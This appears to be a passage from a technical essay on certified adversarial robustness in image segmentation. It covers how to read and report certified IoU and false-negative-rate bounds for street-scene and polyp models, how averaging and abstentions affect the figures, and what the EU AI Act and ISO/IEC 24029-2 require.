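Mangal and colleagues agree that a norm ball restricts attackers in ways that reality does not and may give them more control over the input than they have. They defend robustness within the ball as a minimum requirement for models in security-critical uses. A norm is exact enough to use in a proof, whereas nobody has a formal definition of when two images mean the same thing to a person, and a second network trained to judge this could itself be fooled.

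This defence is reasonable, but meeting a minimum requirement is not enough to make a model secure.

Cullen and colleagues also worry that people will read "guarantee" as blanket protection and neglect other security measures, which they call security theatre. They consider the objection that even partial protection is better than none, and reply that false confidence could cancel the benefit. The risk is plausible, but its size is unknown, and they offer no measurements of how deployers respond to certificates. They point to studies of how users understand privacy guarantees and call for similar work on certificates.

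Cullen, Liu and Montague (2023) warned in *Et Tu Certifications* that releasing certificates can reduce security by helping attackers find better adversarial examples. The 2025 paper therefore recommends showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. A hospital or regulator could still inspect them, but it would be unwise to display every pixel's radius in a public interface.

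### What laws and standards ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to the European Commission's online edition of *Article 15*, this includes measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate". The article, as adopted, sets no perturbation norm, budget or error ceiling and does not mention certificates. Providers must declare their accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, but that paragraph does not require a worst-case figure under attack.

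Article 15 leaves measurement to benchmarks and methods that the Commission is supposed to encourage. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte and colleagues (2025) identify shortcomings in the provisions and try to connect their legal terms with machine-learning research. They separate adversarial robustness from non-adversarial robustness, which often concerns a shift between the training data and the conditions of use. A certified ℓ2 bound is mainly evidence of adversarial robustness. It provides little evidence of how a model will perform with a new endoscope whose images all look slightly different from the training images.

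The high-risk requirements do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment effective 27 July 2026 delayed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in critical infrastructure. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, including medical devices, they now apply from 2 August 2028. An endoscopy assistant would probably be in this second group.

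*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites the late arrival of technical standards in its recitals as one reason for the amendment. It also allows the Commission to limit some of the Act's requirements where product law already offers equivalent protection, so medical-device rules may partly determine what is required. A manufacturer could offer the FNR ceiling of 0.14 as evidence under Article 15, but would have to justify both the budget of 0.25 and the acceptable FNR, because the article specifies neither.

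The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) provides a methodology for selecting, applying and managing formal methods that prove robustness properties of neural networks. Its table of contents lists criteria for stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability. A certified bound on the share of labels that can change seems to fit under stability. The standard's stated scope covers how to assess robustness with these methods and includes no level of robustness that a product must reach.

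EASA's outline of AI assurance in aviation allows a certified bound as supporting evidence of robustness but does not specifically require one.

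## How to read and report a certified degradation figure

For the class "person" in the Cityscapes street scenes, Massena and colleagues publish these bounds on the intersection over union (IoU):

| Budget ε | Certified IoU of "person" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 47.37% |
| 0.01 | 31.76% |
| 0.025 | 21.15% |
| 0.05 | 11.43% |
| 0.075 | 6.49% |
| 0.1 | 3.83% |

A budget of zero leaves the image unchanged, so 47.37% is the clean result. The last row guarantees that no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of up to 0.1 pushes the IoU below 3.83%, but it doesn't show that some perturbation gets it that low. The column heading, "Worst Reachable Class IoU", suggests that one does, although Massena and colleagues call the underlying bound pessimistic elsewhere in the paper. "Certified lower bound on class IoU" would be a better heading. Without an attack on this class, the true worst case at ε = 0.1 could be anywhere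 between 3.83% and 47.37%.

The budgets need checking because the printed derivation of the IoU bound omits a factor of 1/(√2·L). If the code behind the table omits it too and L is 1, the 3.83% figure holds only up to ε = 0.071.

### Why the bound collapses for a small class

An attacker can severely reduce the IoU of a small class without erasing any of its pixels. Suppose a 1024 by 1024 street scene contains 10,000 person pixels and 400,000 road pixels, and the clean mask is perfect. The table shows the effect of adding only false positives, either all to "person" or all to "road".

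| False positives added | IoU of "person" | IoU of "road" | Pixel accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 67% | 99% | 99.5% |
| 20,000 | 33% | 95% | 98% |
| 90,000 | 10% | 82% | 91% |

The same number of wrong pixels barely affects the large class. Massena and colleagues likewise attribute the difficulty of certifying "person" to its small share of pixels.

Small objects also have a larger share of their pixels on the border, where the network's margins are often thin. In a square of 100 by 100 pixels, 4% of the pixels lie on the border, compared with 36% in a square of 10 by 10.

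The bound falls quickly as ε grows because the capacity in the knapsack calculation scales with ε². Raising ε from 0.01 to 0.1 multiplies the capacity by a hundred, which is enough to flip a hundred times as many pixels if each uses about the same amount of capacity.

Some of the collapse may be real, since Halmosi and colleagues found that attacks on other networks erased small objects. But at ε = 0.01, an attacker limited to 8-bit files could change only six of the image's 3.1 million values by one grey level each. For that attacker, I expect most of the certified fall from 47% to 32% to be slack in the bound.

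### Two halves of a table that seem to disagree

For the polyp images, Massena and colleagues report bounds on the false negative rate (FNR). One list gives the highest FNR that a given budget allows, and a separate list gives the budget that a given FNR requires, so entries in the same row of the table don't correspond.

| Budget ε | Certified FNR | Mean budget required | To reach an FNR of |
|---|---|---|---|
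| 0.1 | 0.612 | 0.423 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.768 | 0.563 | 0.85 |
| 0.3 | 0.871 | 0.675 | 0.95 |

On the left, the bound allows an FNR of 0.768 at a budget of 0.2. On the right, an FNR of only 0.70 requires a budget of 0.423. These results would contradict each other for a single image, because both would come from the same sorted list of pixels. A budget of 0.2 would then be enough for an FNR of 0.70 as well.

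The likely explanation is that the left half averages errors at a fixed budget, while the right half averages budgets at a fixed error. Massena and colleagues say they averaged the required budgets over the test images. The certified FNRs are presumably averages too, because if they were maxima, a single polyp that the network missed completely would raise the figure to 1.

A few very robust images can raise the average budget a great deal while hardly lowering the average FNR. Here is an invented test set of ten images that comes close to the published figures:

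| Images | Certified FNR at ε = 0.2 | Budget required for an FNR of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight fragile ones | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| Two robust ones | 0.10 | 1.70 |
| Mean of all ten | 0.76 | 0.42 |

The two robust images can lower the mean FNR by only a limited amount, because an FNR can't go below zero. Budgets have no upper limit, and these two images account for 0.34 of the mean budget of 0.42.

This explanation is an inference, because Massena and colleagues don't publish results for individual images. But the published averages show that the images differ considerably, provided they describe the same network and test set. The average certified FNR at ε = 0.3 is 0.871, which is possible only if at least 57% of the images have a certified FNR of 0.70 or more. Those images need a budget of at most 0.3 to reach 0.70. The mean budget needed is 0.423, so the other images must need at least 0.59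 on average. It isn't possible to tell from these averages whether a few images are extremely robust or many are moderately so. The illustrated polyp has a ceiling of 0.14 at a budget of 0.25, which fits either case, although it came from a smaller version of the network.

The certificate allows an average FNR of 0.768 at an attack budget less than half of 0.423. Someone who saw only the right half might miss this and conclude that the average FNR stays below 0.70 for any budget under 0.423.

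### What happens to bounds when they are averaged

If every image has a valid FNR ceiling, the mean of the ceilings is a valid ceiling for the mean FNR. But readers can infer little from it about any one patient. An average ceiling of 0.612 could mean that every polyp may lose 61% of its pixels, or that 61% of the polyps may be missed entirely while the rest stay intact. A doctor might still notice most of the polyps in the first case, but not in the second.

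A distribution would be more informative. For their attacks, Halmosi and Jelasity plotted the share of images that need a perturbation larger than a given size before 90% of the pixels are wrong. The certified equivalent would be the share of polyp images whose certified FNR stays at or below, say, 0.20 at each budget. Plotting this would take almost no extra computation, because the certificate already produces a figure for every image.

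Averaging IoU bounds requires more care. An evaluator can average the IoU image by image or pool the pixels of all images first. Pooling the worst mask of each image may not give a valid bound. Suppose one image has 100 person pixels, all of them found, and the budget is enough either to erase 50 or to add 110 false ones. Adding false positives lowers this image's IoU to 100/210 (48%), while erasing pixels lowers it to 50/100 (50%). Suppose the worst mask of a second image has an overlap of 200 pixels and a combined area of 1,000. The pooled IoU is then 300/1,210 (25%) with the false positives but 250/1,100 (23%) with the erasure, so pooling the worst mask of each image overstates the worst-case IoU.

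Pooling these two worst masks gives 300/1,210, or 24.8%. If the attacker erases the 50 pixels in the first image instead, the pooled IoU is 250/1,100, or 22.7%. The 24.8% is therefore not a lower bound on the pooled IoU. Getting a lower bound requires choosing the masks to minimize the pooled IoU from the start.

If an image contains no people and the clean mask contains no false person pixels, the IoU is 0/0, and a single false positive makes it zero. Excluding such images or counting them as perfect can change the average substantially, so the report should state which rule it uses.

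### What belongs beside the figure

Here is the necessary information for the "person" bound of 3.83%:

| Item | For this figure |
|---|---|
| Norm and budget | ℓ2, up to 0.1 for the whole image |
| Input | 1024 × 1024 colour image, values from 0 to 1 |
| Clean performance | 47.37% |
| Type of guarantee | Deterministic, if L and the software are correct |
| Abstentions | None; every pixel gets a label |
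| Averaging over images | Not stated |
| Certified model | The Lipschitz network itself |
| Attack figure | None for this class |

**Norm, budget and scaling.** An ℓ2 certificate at radius 0.1 covers an attacker who may change every value of this image only if each change is at most 0.014 grey levels. Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, addresses a similar mismatch between the attacker's norm and the certificate's. The attacker may change each of a set of network-traffic features by up to 0.05, but the certificate uses ℓ2. With 14 such features, the certified radius must be at least 0.05 · √14, or about 0.19, to cover every permitted change. Li reports how many samples reach this radius and warns against reading the method as a full certificate in the attacker's norm.

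Even a correctly stated radius needs context. Cullen and colleagues point out that a radius of 2 could include all the other samples in one dataset and none in another.

The clean performance used to calculate a certified loss has to come from the certified network. On Cityscapes, the certified pixel accuracy at ε = 0.1 (81.80%) and the clean accuracy of 92.07% come from two different networks, so the 10.3-point difference between them is not a certified loss. Massena and colleagues don't give the clean accuracy of the certified network.

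The average clean FNR on the polyp images is missing too. If it were 0.20, an attacker with a budget of 0.1 could add at most 0.41 before reaching the bound of 0.612. If it were 0.50, the attacker could add at most 0.11, and the network's ordinary errors would be the bigger problem.

**Failure probability.** SegCertify's failure probability of 0.001 on Cityscapes applies to a whole image, so we should expect at most one in 1,000 images to contain a false certificate. The unit matters because 0.001 per pixel would be a far weaker guarantee. Sampling methods like the one from Hashemi and colleagues need two numbers, the share of random perturbations covered and the confidence in that share.

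**Abstentions.** Suppose a smoothed model labels 80 of 100 pixels, abstains on the other 20, and gets 76 right with a certificate. Its certified accuracy is 76% if abstentions count as errors, but 95% if the evaluator leaves them out. *Robust Privacy* (2026), which applies smoothing to protect private inputs, reports abstentions because leaving them out would overstate the guarantee. Its attack experiments, however, require the model to always answer, so that an attack can't fail merely because the model abstained.

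Abstentions can dominate the result. In Li's experiments on one dataset, the abstention rate fell from 68% to 8% when he added noise only to features that the attacker could control.

A smoothing certificate applies to the vote over the base network's predictions on many noisy copies of an image. The guarantee is lost if the base network is run only once per frame to save time, even though the weights are the same.

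Massena and colleagues evaluated the Lipschitz bound on the whole Cityscapes test set, but SegCertify on only 100 images because it was so slow. At ε = 0.1, SegCertify's best result was only 1.3 points higher. Its published uncertainty of 0.33 points is the spread over five runs. If every run used the same 100 images, that figure excludes the uncertainty from the choice of images. If certified accuracy varied between images with a standard deviation of 10 points, that choice alone would add about one point of uncertainty.

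**The attack figure.** *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) sets a good example for classifiers by reporting clean accuracy, certified accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, side by side. A segmentation report should name every attack, its number of steps and the rule for combining results. Otherwise, "accuracy under attack" could mean accuracy under PDPGD alone or under the full set of ten attacks from Halmosi and colleagues, and these two figures differed by more than 16 points for one model.

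### Comparing two models

Suppose two models have these pixel accuracies on the same images at the same budget:

| Model | Certified | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 75% |
| B | 65% | 68% |

B has the better certificate, but A holds up better under attack. The table is consistent with true worst cases of 72% for A and 66% for B, which would make A more robust, but also with 62% for A and 67% for B, which would make B more robust. Neither column therefore shows which is more robust.

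A stronger attack or a tighter certificate could settle which model is more robust. If a stronger attack brought A down to 64%, B would certainly be more robust, because its certificate guarantees 65%. If a tighter certificate for A guaranteed 69%, A would certainly be more robust, because an attack has already brought B down to 68%. The comparison is conclusive only when one model's certified figure is higher than the other's attack figure.

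Brau and colleagues explain why robustness and certifiability don't always occur together. A network trained on heavily altered images may be hard to fool, but there may be no way to prove it. A linear classifier always has an exact certificate, but its certified radii are tiny if its margins are small.

This can also happen with whole training methods. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) found that networks trained for one kind of certificate had higher clean and robust error than adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training provides no certificate, so someone who looked only at certificates could easily pick the less robust network.

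Even a ranking by certified accuracy alone can depend on the budget. The classifier training method in *Adaptive Certified Training* (2023) certified more inputs than a baseline at small budgets and fewer at large ones. When the researchers tuned the baseline to match the method's clean accuracy, the baseline had the lower certified accuracy at large budgets. A certified figure reported at one budget without clean accuracy may therefore reflect a tradeoff between accuracy and robustness more than a better method. Plotting certified accuracy over several budgets, starting at zero, avoids much of this problem.

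### Putting the figure into words

A news article or product sheet might summarise the "person" table like this:

> An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can cut the network's IoU for people from 47% to 4%.

The sentence turns a limit on the damage into a successful attack. It also leaves out the norm and the scale of the input, without which the budget has no meaning. Provided the code includes the factor missing from the printed derivation, an accurate version would be:

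On clean Cityscapes images of 1024 by 1024 pixels with values from 0 to 1, this Lipschitz network's IoU for people is 47.37%. No perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of up to 0.1 can push it below 3.83%. This bound is deterministic, but the true worst-case IoU may be much higher, and Massena and colleagues report no attack on this class.
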